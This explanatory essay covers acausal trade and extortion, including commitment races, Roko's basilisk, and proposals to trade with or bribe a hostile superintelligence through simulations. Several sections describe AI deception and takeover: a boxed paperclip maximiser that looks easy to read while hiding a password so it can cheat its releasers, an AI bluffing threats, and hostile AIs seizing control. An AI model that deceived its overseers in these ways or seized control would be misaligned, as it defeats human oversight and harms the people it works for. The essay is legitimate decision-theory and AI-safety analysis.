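Distant civilisations can't destroy each other's property, so in a trade, one side can reduce the other's gains only by helping it less. At worst, the trade collapses and both sides return to the default outcome. But if one side has committed to punishing refusal and the other has committed to refusing, both end up below the default. A commitment race is therefore more dangerous when it involves threats than when it involves only the terms of a trade.

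### Agents that can't be argued with

The hardest opponent in a commitment race is what participants in this debate call a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple that anyone who thinks about it can tell it will never change its demand. The best response seems to be to give in. The post's author at first dismissed such agents, reasoning that they would either be too stupid to have any power or have been created by someone more intelligent, in which case the negotiation would really be with the creator.

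On 16 April, three days after giving the 75 per cent estimate, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy of refusing and give in to any rock that made its commitment without knowing about the exception. In the pie example, giving in to a claim of 70 per cent leaves an agent with 30 instead of 9. The exception also seems to give no one a reason to become a rock, because it excludes everyone who took it into account. But if sensible agents adopt it, becoming a rock is a winning strategy for anyone who doesn't realise that it is, and the race to become one resumes.

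The flaw emerged in an exchange with a commenter who had a different reason for refusing. Refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, even though the rock can no longer respond. If rocks are often the remains of greedy agents, others will learn to suspect all rocks, and the trick will stop working. The author thought this might be the better account, though it requires a simple agent to be influenced by the decisions of a much more complex one that it can't simulate. The author suggested this might be possible if the complex agent's decision rests on simpler reasoning that the simple agent can imagine.

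The author no longer claimed that resisting threats is easy as long as you don't simulate anyone before committing, but still maintained that the pie rule can stop a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster.

The exception would help a threatener that committed before thinking about how its targets would respond, but it wouldn't help the paperclip AI if the AI had worked this out first. A threatener that commits this early needs less predictive access than any other, and even benefits from having less. But it still has to choose a harm its targets dread and a demand they can meet, and it is more likely to get these wrong if it commits after little thought.

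### Whether updateless agents avoid the race

Being updateless may not make it safe for a civilisation to look. An updateless civilisation would follow the policy it had chosen before looking, but Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this only moves the difficulty back to the choice of policy. The agent has to choose using its initial beliefs, which may be badly mistaken.

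His main example is the game of Chicken. A driver who plans to go straight only if the other swerves will avoid a crash, but an opponent who can predict this plan can win by going straight. The driver could instead commit to going straight whatever happens. An updateless driver who starts out believing that most opponents are timid will make this commitment, and if both drivers make it, they crash.

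An agent can run into the same problem just by thinking. Soto describes a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is already fixed, but an agent that hasn't calculated it can still treat it as a coin toss and commit to paying. If the agent calculates the digit first and finds that it is on the losing side, it may no longer want to pay, so it can lose a strategic advantage by doing the arithmetic. Similarly, it can learn about an opponent by thinking about game theory, without simulating anyone.

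Yudkowsky replied that a properly updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't hurt it unless someone punishes it for having learned. If he is right, refusing to look is a defence only for agents who would change their minds after looking.

Soto accepted that updateless agents can learn safely in this sense, but was concerned that they must decide in advance which information should affect their actions. More flexibility helps them avoid clashes but exposes them to more exploitation, and no single rule gives the right balance for all initial beliefs. Updateless agents who start with different beliefs may therefore still adopt incompatible policies.

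Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining is like playing the copy, because agents that get better at finding ways to cooperate also get better at finding ways to take a larger share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would easily avoid commitment races.

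Another commenter proposed that agents should let their calculations affect their decisions but stay updateless about observations, so that they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that such agents lose money in the version with pi. Soto objected that other agents might keep the advantages of committing before they calculate, and could exploit agents who gave them up.

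Another suggestion was that a civilisation could make itself hard to simulate. An agent could base its decision on a quantum random number, or on obscure details of its own past that would be hard to reconstruct. Schelling explains the secret ballot in a similar way. Intimidating voters who can't prove how they voted is useless, because punishment can't depend on their vote. If the paperclip AI couldn't tell whether a civilisation had made paperclips, the civilisation would have no reason to make them. But being hard to simulate would also prevent a potential trading partner from telling whether the civilisation had kept its side of a bargain, and a threatener from seeing that it was committed to refusing.

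### Commitments that can be withdrawn

If the danger comes from committing too early, one remedy is a cooling-off period. In one proposed scheme, agents register their commitments with a shared system that timestamps them. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it before then. The agent that registered later can make its final decision depend on the earlier agent's. Both submit these decisions in concealed form, and anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so neither agent gains by announcing its decision.

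Suppose two drivers playing Chicken each lose 100 if they crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 10 and the second loses 20. Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. If the commitments take effect immediately, they crash. If they take effect after a one-minute delay, Bob can withdraw his if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, so she gets 10 and he loses 20. Both would do better if Bob used the delay to offer a deal in which they both stop, he pays her 1, and he publicly admits that she was braver. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1.

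The scheme needs a clock and a register that both sides trust, and a way to stop them from making binding commitments elsewhere. Distant civilisations have none of these. They could still adopt revocable commitments on their own, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a drawback. Two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible. But an AI that foresaw the other's promise would have a reason to demand more, so each might prefer a commitment it couldn't withdraw.

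The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflicts between powerful AIs, therefore looks for ways to make conflict less harmful without changing what either side demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. One example is a surrogate goal, where a civilisation starts to care about something trivial, such as whether anyone makes a certain kind of useless object, and responds to threats to make these objects just as it would to threats of torture. A threatener would lose no bargaining power by switching to the trivial threat, and would have a reason to switch if that threat took fewer resources to carry out. If the civilisation then refused the threatener's demands, the threatener would make the useless objects instead of torturing anyone.

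The agenda acknowledges that agents might demand more once conflict does them less harm, and that others might therefore refuse to take part. A surrogate goal also works only if the threatener knows about it, so a distant threatener has to predict the target in some detail before choosing what to threaten. A civilisation that relied on a surrogate goal would therefore want threateners to predict it accurately, even if it preferred not to predict them.

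## Humans trying to predict a superintelligence

The civilisation in the paperclip story has an AI that can run the simulation and help check whether the threat is real. People without such help would have to predict a mind far more capable than theirs, while that mind might predict them very well. Two thought experiments put people in this position, one as traders and the other as targets of a threat.

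### Releasing a paperclip maximiser

Agents that follow updateless or functional decision theory can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they do so only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks some people misunderstand these theories when they expect an AI that follows them to leave humanity a few stars, even if it was built to make as many paperclips as possible.

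In Soares's example, people have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box. It makes no paperclips while it stays there, but if they let it out, it will eventually control everything that anyone could reach from Earth. They would like to release it in return for half of that. The AI is in causal contact with them, but nothing could force it to hand over their half later, so the bargain rests on their prediction of a choice it will make long after its release, much as an acausal trade would. Soares expects a real AI to manipulate its way out of the box, but he sets that aside.

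Suppose the people inspect the AI's code, understand only some of it, and put the chance that it would share at 50 per cent. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which may look better than waiting for somebody else's AI to take over, so they let it out. When the time comes to share, the AI asks whether they would have acted differently if it had been going to cheat. They wouldn't have, because a cheat would have looked the same to them. The table shows how much of the universe the AI gets:

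| | AI shares | AI keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| People release it on a 50 per cent guess | 1/2 | 1 |
| People can tell which it will do | 1/2 | 0 |

Sharing benefits the AI only in the second row. The people would make the same guess about every AI that looks like this one, so this AI's choice makes no difference to whether they release it. This would be true even if the guess were accurate on average, with half of those AIs caring enough about people to share with them. So d is zero, which is below even the tiny threshold in Newcomb's problem.

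The people needn't be perfect judges. If they release the AI with probability *r* when it will share and *t* when it will cheat, it gets an average of *r*/2 of the universe by sharing and *t* by cheating. Sharing is better for the AI if *r* is more than twice *t*. People who always released honest AIs would have to catch more than half of the cheats. If they asked for only 1 per cent of the universe, catching more than 1 per cent of the cheats would be enough.

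An AI in this position has a reason to make itself easy to read, as Bobble did. But it gets twice as many paperclips if it only seems easy to read. Soares imagines an AI with an obscure password hidden in its code. The AI cooperates with anyone who understands it well enough to find the password and cheats everyone else. A distant superintelligence could find the password and trade with it. People who understood nearly all the rest of the code but missed the password would get nothing, so understanding most of a mind may not raise d at all.

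People who release an AI on a guess resemble the unconditional cooperators in program games. Soares doubts that many other agents would punish the AI for exploiting these people, or that those agents could offer the AI enough to make up for half the universe.

Even people who could spot a cheat would have to check what the AI was promising. Soares supposes for simplicity that they want diamonds. They would have to find the AI's concept of a diamond, confirm that it matched theirs, and make sure no hidden part of its mind could cancel the commitment later. What people actually want is much harder to specify. They would also have to make their decision depend on the size of the share, or the AI could offer them very little.

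Soares concludes that anyone who could do all this could probably build an AI that shared their values, so they wouldn't need to bargain. They could also demand better terms, for example by keeping the paperclip maximiser switched off unless it designed a new AI that would verifiably spend 0.1 per cent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what people want.

This conclusion depends on whether understanding a mind well enough to trust it is much easier than designing a trustworthy one. Checking is often easier than creating, as with mathematical proofs. Soares acknowledges that the answer isn't clear. If he is right, by the time people could trade with a superintelligence, they could design a trustworthy one themselves and would no longer need the trade.

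### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user of the online forum LessWrong named Roko described a future AI that would punish people who hadn't helped to create it. He had in mind a benevolent superintelligence that would do what humanity would want on reflection. As LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs it, his argument went roughly as follows:

1. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible.
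2. It might therefore commit to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them.
3. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would be more likely to come into existence.
4. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they would be better able to model it.

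The name comes from the fourth step. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and just hearing the argument supposedly put people at risk.

Roko was arguing against building such an AI, as Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. Many later accounts instead present his argument as an appeal for donations. Other users rejected the argument, both as a reason to build one and as a reason not to. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which drew far more attention to it. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He was angry that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself believed was dangerous, and he worried that some variant might work.

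Later versions drop the benevolence and suppose only that the AI wants to exist. In every version, the people the AI threatens act before it exists, so it can't cause them to do anything. It may learn from records what they did, but its influence on them depends on their ability to predict it.

If humans could predict a superintelligence perfectly, its threat might work. In a case described on LessWrong, an earlier agent has the exact source code of a later one, so it can see whether the later agent would really punish a decision already in the past. People today don't have the source code of a future superintelligence.

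### Why the AI would do better to bluff

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) defends Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation of why the threat fails. Yudkowsky first argues that it isn't enough to object that punishing people uses resources and can't change what they did, because that objection relies on causal decision theory.

His main objection is that the AI would most like people to believe the threat, comply, and never find out that it was a bluff. Bluffing corresponds to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who expects cooperation. To prevent this, a person would have to distinguish an AI that would really punish refusal from one that would only appear to. A person who can't do this will act the same way in either case, so the AI gains nothing by following through and has no reason to punish anyone.

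The paperclip maximiser's promise failed this same test, and d is again zero. Suppose, with Baumann's amounts, that the AI gains 1,000 from each person who complies and loses 500 for each one it punishes. If 10 per cent of people comply out of fear whatever the AI would really do, it gains an average of 100 per person by bluffing but loses an average of 350 if it punishes those who refuse. Following through would be better only if it raised compliance above 40 per cent.

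Yudkowsky thinks two AIs might know each other well enough to overcome this obstacle if both tried hard to cooperate. But as far as he knows, nobody on Earth could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He says there are other obstacles too, but he won't describe them in case this argument has a flaw, so nobody else can assess them.

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, adds that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from simulating it in enough detail to make a specific conditional deal. He guesses this would take at least a planet-sized brain and a lot of prior thought about rationality and moral philosophy. Anyone who could do it would probably also know how to trade with minds that don't extort.

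The same reasoning applies to an AI that promises to reward people for creating it. If they can't tell whether it will pay, it can accept their help and keep the reward. Poor predictive access on the weaker side therefore undermines trade and threats alike:

| | Promise of a reward | Threat of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI has to deliver | People comply | People refuse |
| What it saves by not delivering | The reward | The cost of punishing |
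| Its reason to deliver if people can't tell | None | None |

People would do no better as threateners. Soares considers a plan in which people make copies of an AI miserable unless it gives humanity a share of the universe, even though this would leave them somewhat worse off. They would have to be able to tell whether the AI gives in to threats, and they would have to carry out the threat even after seeing that it doesn't. Someone who proposes the plan because it might work doesn't meet the second condition, since if people make a threat only because they hope it will succeed, the AI has a reason to be an agent that doesn't give in to threats.

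### Compliance out of fear

In the example above, the AI gains 100 per person without punishing anyone. Fear can therefore produce compliance without accurate modelling, and an AI could benefit from this. Hope can have the same effect. The people who released the paperclip maximiser on a guess gave it the whole universe in return for a promise it had no reason to keep. So compliance without accurate modelling does not necessarily favour threats over trade.

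Whether fear is more powerful than hope is a question about human psychology. Raemon reports that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar. Explanations rarely satisfy these users, who tend to look for exceptions that nobody has addressed. But worrying about a threat doesn't mean complying with it. Bensinger notes that the websites describing the basilisk as a way to solicit donations never cited an example of anyone doing this.

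An AI that benefited from such fear wouldn't be practising acausal extortion as defined here, because it would have no policy of harming those who refuse and might never have considered one. Frightened people would have helped it because they were mistaken about what it would do, and its ability to predict them would have played no part.

People also can't work out what to do from fear alone. Several different AIs might be built, and helping one could hinder another that would punish them for it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 post that disputes the usual reassurances, replies that these AIs might coordinate on a common demand. Even then, people would have to work out what the demand was, much as they have to work out what the AI understands by a diamond in the release example.

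### Whether slight influence would be enough

A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI couldn't punish people simply because doing so made them slightly more likely to cooperate. If the AI gained enough from existing, even a small increase in the probability of its creation might justify the resources used for punishment.

Following through on a threat can be worthwhile even if it raises compliance only slightly. Suppose it would raise compliance from 10 to 11 per cent. The AI would gain an extra 10 per person on average and would have to punish the 89 per cent who refused. This would be worthwhile if it lost less than about 11 on each punishment. An AI with vast resources might lose less than that, so the bluffing argument works only if following through has almost no effect on compliance, or reduces it.

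The 2026 post argues that a human's chance of correctly predicting a superintelligence's decision could be well above zero, because the human needn't understand most of the superintelligence to predict one decision. If that decision depends only on a short argument, a human can follow the argument too. This is reasonable in general, since proof-seeking programs can cooperate without simulating each other.

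The short argument leaves out bluffing. An AI could go through the same reasoning as the person, notice that the person will reach the same conclusion whether or not it follows through, and then not follow through. The 2026 post replies that if the AI can logically discard the argument, the person was wrong to think it sound. But that supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a person who realises the argument is unsound has no reason to comply.

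The influence could also be negative. When Roko published his argument, another user objected that threats of torture would make people storm the institute working on the AI instead of giving it money. Roko agreed, and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". If enough people reacted like this, a policy of punishment would make the AI less likely to exist, and d would be negative.

The same objection arises for trade if people ask for very little. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the universe in Soares's sense. An AI that had promised people one would have a reason to deliver it if there was more than about a 10⁻²⁴ chance that its release had depended on whether it would deliver. That is roughly the chance of 80 fair coins all landing heads. Soares thinks a superintelligence could be even more certain than this that people hadn't been able to tell whether it would keep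 its promise. It could study records of what they did, or even scans of their brains, and find that they had looked in the wrong place.

The claim that people have less than a 10⁻²⁴ chance of having read a superintelligence correctly is the least secure part of the case against both trade and threats. It is much harder to be confident of this than to accept that people can't read a superintelligence reliably, and Soares himself calls it a guess. The fewer resources the AI needs to follow through, the more the argument depends on such a low probability, and this is equally true of rewards and punishments.

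None of this gives readers a reason to fear for themselves. Reading about the basilisk doesn't give someone the detailed knowledge of a particular AI that the threat would require, and a person who ignores the threat gives no AI a reason to make it. Raemon adds that if such threats were dangerous, thinking about them further would be the wrong response, and if they aren't, worrying about them is a waste of time. He suggests that people who can't stop worrying do something else, look after their sleep and exercise, and talk to a friend or a therapist.

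### When AIs do the predicting

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, accepts that acausal trade and extortion between humans and AIs probably don't work. But in a comment on Raemon's post, he says he is "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. The argument that they don't work relies on humans being poor predictors, so it no longer applies when AIs predict on humans' behalf.

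Dai thinks that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. He therefore wants civilisation to preserve and improve its ability to do philosophy. He also wants AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

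Better prediction would remove the obstacle to trade as well. In his original response to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that any acausal trade worth making should wait for a friendly AI, meaning one that people can trust to act in their interests. He suggested that such an AI could also cancel out whatever people had done for their blackmailers, so nobody would have a reason to blackmail them.

Delegating the prediction to an AI doesn't remove the problem in Soares's example. People would still have to decide whether to trust the AI inspecting other minds for them. If they couldn't tell a faithful adviser from one pursuing its own aims, they would be relying on the same kind of guess as the people who released the paperclip maximiser.

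## Rescue deals between worlds that survived AI and worlds that did not

People who had built a trustworthy superintelligence could rely on it to read other minds for them, and might also use it to help people elsewhere who had failed to build one. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity builds safe AI and spreads through the universe, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate societies about to lose control of an AI. Humanity would then reward the simulated AIs that spared their makers. A real AI that had just taken over a planet couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare its makers too.

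### Ten planets for one

In each simulation, a hostile AI takes over while the civilisation that survived by building safe AI watches what it does. To earn 10 real planets, the hostile AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It can then try to conquer the rest of the universe. It can use the planets it earns as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that doesn't meet the conditions gets at best a server to run on.

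Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it is in a simulation with probability *q*. Sparing people gains it 10 planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one planet if it isn't. This is worthwhile when

10*q* > 1 − *q*

so *q* must exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In one of Matolcsi's examples, half of all civilisations succeed and each of these runs two simulations. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so *q* is two thirds and the AI gains more than six planets on average.

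The survivors would give up 10 planets to save one. Many people would happily give up some distant planets to keep everyone on another Earth alive, but Matolcsi accepts that someone who values every inhabited planet equally would think the 10-for-one trade a bad deal.

Sparing people might also slow the AI down, because the fastest way to start colonising space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. He estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources the AI could reach by at most a hundred-millionth. That is far more than 10 planets, but he thinks the survivors could give up about a ten-millionth of their own resources to make up for it.

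### What each side must predict

The people whose lives are at stake don't have to predict anything, unlike the people who release Soares's paperclip maximiser. The other parties do:

1. The survivors must know enough about hostile AIs and their makers to build simulations that a newly powerful AI can't distinguish from reality. If computer simulations aren't good enough, Matolcsi suggests letting life evolve on real planets under a fake sky.
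2. The hostile AI must predict that civilisations like its makers' would run these simulations if they succeeded, and must work out what they would reward. He thinks this resembles what AIs already do in training when they predict which answers people will approve of. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI could read it as evidence.
3. The AI must bind itself before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The rules disqualify any AI that investigates first.
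4. The survivors must check that the AI has really bound itself. They can do this by inspecting its code, because they are running it.

The third step relies on the AI not knowing whether it is in the real world. If it learned that it was, it would have no reason to spare anyone unless it was updateless or cared about what similar AIs receive elsewhere. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that the AI would have to spare people during its takeover and just afterwards, when it might not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations.

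Commenters also disagreed about whether the survivors need to run many simulations. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere cares only about the total number of planets given in return. If one civilisation in 1,000 succeeds, it must give just over 999 planets to make up for the one that each of the other 999 AIs gives up. It makes no difference whether one AI gets them all or 100 AIs get about 10 each. Matolcsi agrees, but thinks the first AI to take over might not reason this way. Running many simulations could persuade even a causal decision theorist, since an AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation expects its own behaviour to cause the reward.

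A hostile AI that won could run simulations too. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, imagines it rewarding young AIs for ignoring people and pursuing their own goals. It would have far more resources to do this than humanity if humanity rarely won. Matolcsi replies that the AI would also have to offer more than humanity, and that it wouldn't give up much for one planet, whereas many people would give up a great deal for Earth. Another commenter asks why the AI should expect its simulators to descend from humans, since civilisations descended from crows might want to reward kindness to crows.

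### Whether the survivors would pay

The survivors would have to give up resources after they were safe, when doing so could no longer help them. Wei Dai doubts that anyone alive today can commit them to it. He compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth that way. Dai replies that even this fraction would matter to people who could always find a good use for more resources.

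If the AI puts the chance of payment at one half, the reward is worth five planets to it instead of ten, and *q* must exceed one sixth. Uncertainty about payment therefore doesn't rule out the deal. One commenter advised against any firm commitment, because acausal trade might turn out to be dangerous. Matolcsi promised only to argue for the scheme if he survives and nobody has found a serious reason against it.

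### Finding the civilisations that fell

Soares's main objection was that survivors couldn't tell which civilisations had fallen or what their AIs wanted. He compared the problem to reconstructing the history of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. After billions of years, anyone who measures the gas's temperature and pressure can describe plausible arrangements of its particles. But almost none of those arrangements would lead back to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors could easily imagine plausible civilisations, but most of these would never have existed.

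Suppose that after all their research, the survivors can't distinguish the civilisation they want to rescue from 2^*k* − 1 other equally likely candidates. They then have *k* bits of remaining uncertainty. If they divide a payment equally among the candidates, the share that reaches the right AI is

2^(−*k*)

Paying one candidate chosen at random gives the same average. The table shows what happens to a payment of a million planets:

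| Bits of uncertainty | Candidates | Average payment to the right AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 planets |
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 planets |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.95 of a planet |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.0009 of a planet |

Ten bits divide the payment by about a thousand, and 20 bits by about a million. If sparing people requires the AI to give up one planet, and successful civilisations are as common as failed ones, the deal works at 19 bits but fails at 20. Doubling the payment offsets only one more bit.

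If successful civilisations are rare, this further dilutes what survivors can offer. Soares puts the limit at 75 bits of dilution, beyond which even a whole universe couldn't buy one star. A success rate of one civilisation in a billion accounts for 30 bits. He guesses that survivors who devoted whole stars to the research would still have at least 50 bits of uncertainty, for a total of at least 80. He thinks it could easily be 1,000.

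His argument assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A 20 per cent chance of success may reflect people's uncertainty about whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail, rather than the share of branches that succeed. Branches that split off recently would contain the same people, who might badly want to save their other selves, but those branches would probably have failed too. Branches that split off long ago would include more survivors, but those survivors would have far more civilisations to save.

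Greenblatt thinks Soares underestimates how many branches survive. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether some useful researcher existed. If that person's work lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, at least about that fraction of branches should survive, which corresponds to only 33 bits. Soares agreed that 75 bits could change a great deal over 50 years, but not in the last moments before a takeover.

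### Why Soares withdrew the objection

Matolcsi replied that variety among hostile AIs doesn't by itself dilute the payment. Suppose one hostile AI in 1,000 wants paperclips. If the survivors learn this by simulating how such AIs come about, one payment in 1,000 will go towards paperclips. AIs can then expect to gain only a thousandth as many paperclips from the deal as they would if they all wanted paperclips, but they also give up only a thousandth as many by sparing people. The payment is diluted only if the survivors misjudge how common each goal is. If they thought that one AI in a million wanted paperclips, they would pay for paperclips 1,000 times too rarely, a loss of about 10 bits.

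He also gave an example with only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world, while the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation. Neither knows whether it is real or simulated, but both know that the simulated AI will get 10 real planets if it gives up one simulated planet. He expected both AIs to give up a planet, even though the simulators had never imagined an AI that wanted paperclips.

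Soares objected that the AIs in this example are told that they are the only two, whereas a real AI would have to estimate how likely simulators were to choose a world like its own from the enormous number they could imagine. Matolcsi answered that the AI would be just as unsure which worlds physics produces. Every surprising detail of its world would count equally against its being real and its being simulated, so its estimate of *q* wouldn't change.

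The two then agreed to a bet that a panel of judges would decide. While they were settling the terms, Soares changed his mind and called his own argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that hostile AIs should take the deal if the simulations are convincing and simulated AIs don't differ predictably in what they want. He also noted that survivors could wait until real aliens nearby were about to release a hostile AI, and use those aliens instead of an invented civilisation.

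Another commenter, dxu, disputed the concession, arguing that an ideal reasoner would know which histories physics makes likely and could recognise most invented worlds as fakes. Soares agreed that this makes a superintelligence hard to fool, but thought using real aliens would still work. Matolcsi concedes that the scheme has a serious problem if the hostile AI can model real histories much better than the simulators can. He doubts that a young AI could model them better than a civilisation that has long had a superintelligence.

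Soares still thinks the simulation is unnecessary. If survivors meet a hostile AI in space, they can offer to buy its makers or stored copies of them. An AI that expects such offers has a reason to keep the copies. But other aliens might buy these people for purposes of their own, so he thinks their future is more likely to be strange than pleasant.

### Insurance before anyone knows who will fail

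Greenblatt proposed a broader arrangement in which civilisations insure each other. He imagines three planets, each with an even chance of losing control to a hostile AI. If their fates are independent and any planet that succeeds gives up resources to save the others, people die only if all three fail, so the risk to each planet falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Every civilisation would want this agreement before learning whether it would succeed, so an updateless civilisation would honour it even after succeeding.

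Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour trying to join an insurance pool. A more competent civilisation could think a little longer, realise that it was likely to succeed, and decline. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age 10, before starting to smoke. He also likened the case to the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, where an updateless agent sets aside what it knows about the digit. Soares replied that a civilisation's competence may be too closely tied to how it reasons to set aside in this way, and that customers should be suspicious of a contract that is void if they think too hard about it.

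The insurance also works badly if failures are correlated. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that safe AI is too hard for all three planets, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability one sixth. Each planet still has an even chance of failing, but the agreement reduces the risk only to about 40 per cent. Soares considers such correlation likely. Greenblatt thinks that even if the problem is very hard, more than one in 1,000 civilisations similar to humanity would probably succeed, which would be enough to rescue the rest.

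Insurance requires survivors to predict more than Matolcsi's scheme does. They would have to predict whether a fallen civilisation would have helped others if it had succeeded, and help only those that would have. If they helped regardless, a civilisation's willingness to help others would not affect whether it was rescued, and its d would be zero. Soares notes that people who say they would save doomed aliens rarely add this condition, so he thinks their motive is kindness more than trade.

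Greenblatt ended the exchange by guessing that insurance has about a 35 per cent chance of mattering given his own views about the risks, and 20 per cent given Soares's. He and Soares both expect kindness to save more people than insurance.

### The same arithmetic for threats

Soares and Matolcsi discuss the problem of identification only for payments, but the arithmetic can be extended to threats. Suppose the art-lovers want to influence one civilisation through its attachment to its founders. They could promise to build monuments to the founders, or threaten to make copies of the founders suffer. If they can't tell which of 1,024 possible groups are the real founders, they can direct only about a thousandth of their effort at the right group on average, which makes both the promise and the threat about a thousand times weaker.

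How much uncertainty a proposal can withstand depends on the ratio of the stake to the cost of complying. If there is no other uncertainty, d is 2^(−*k*), so complying is worthwhile as long as *k* is below the base-2 logarithm of that ratio:

| Proposal | Stake divided by cost | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The invented trade (3,000 for 1,000) | 3 | 1.6 |
| Baumann's threat ($10,000 unless Bob pays $1,000) | 10 | 3.3 |
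| Oesterheld's trade (100 for 1) | 100 | 6.6 |

Raising the stake extends the limit for both, but as with Alice's threat to Bob, this takes fewer resources for a threatener whose targets usually comply. If only one target in 20 refuses, the threatener can threaten a harm 20 times as large with the same expected resources as if it always had to carry out the threat. This makes up for about 4.3 more bits.

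Neither side needs to identify the founders if it uses something that most civilisations value. The art-lovers could offer to relieve misery in their own region, or threaten to create more, without knowing anything else about the civilisations that care about misery everywhere. The benefit or harm would still have to depend on how such civilisations behave in general. Threats have one advantage, because a trader can relieve only the misery that the default outcome contains, whereas a threatener can create as much as its resources allow. But a trader can also create happy lives, if enough civilisations value them.

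### When a reward counts as a threat

Matolcsi intends the simulations as an offer, but Soares argues that some AIs would class them as a threat and ignore them. It depends on what the AI cares about. Suppose survivors run 999 simulations for every real takeover, and every AI complies:

| What the AI cares about | Nobody runs simulations | Survivors run 999 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips everywhere | It gets its own universe | It gives up one planet, and simulated AIs gain 9,990 |
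| Its own prospects, if it could equally be any copy | It is certain of getting a universe | It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a universe, and otherwise gets 10 planets |

The simulations benefit the first AI, but they make the second far worse off than if nobody had run any. The second AI could comply to avoid ending up with only a server, but the survivors created that danger to influence it. An updateless AI of the second kind should therefore refuse, because survivors who could predict its refusal would have no reason to run the simulations.

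Greenblatt agrees that the simulations could be a threat to such an AI. He adds that an AI that gave in to one group of simulators would have to give in to others, and could lose everything it had. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, partly so that the scheme won't count as a threat. He therefore offers a server even to those that refuse.

But he proposes harsher terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival. If it hands power to a successor that shares human values, the survivors guarantee that it will live. If it merely spares people, it has a 50 per cent chance of survival, and if it needlessly harms them, at most 25 per cent. Even a 25 per cent chance may be better for the AI than never having existed, but it is much worse than ruling a universe in which nobody runs simulations.

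The default outcome is especially hard to settle in a simulation because the simulator creates both the AI and its situation. If the survivors would have run the simulations anyway, perhaps to study history, then adding a reward only improves the AI's prospects and is clearly an offer. If they run the simulations only to change how AIs behave, the simulations wouldn't exist in the default outcome, and an AI that cares about its own prospects has reason to see the simulations as a threat. The AI has to know why the survivors run the simulations to tell whether it faces an offer or a threat, and it can't learn this just by observing its simulated world.

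## Dealing with a whole population instead of one partner

Rescuers and insurers both have to learn a lot about particular civilisations, such as which ones fell and whether they would have helped others. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is meant to avoid this. An agent that practises ECL promotes the values of distant agents who make decisions similarly to it, because doing so is evidence that they do the same. It needs a rough idea of what such agents value overall, but doesn't have to find or model any particular one.

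### Estimating what similar agents value

Oesterheld developed the idea under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". In his version, the suffering-reducers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They estimate which values are common among agents who think about such decisions as they do.
2. They combine these values into one compromise goal, a weighted sum of what the different agents want. The weights give each agent the same gain if all of them adopt the goal.
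3. They pursue this goal in their own region, which mostly means helping others where it costs them little.
4. They take their choice as evidence that agents with other values are making the same choice elsewhere.

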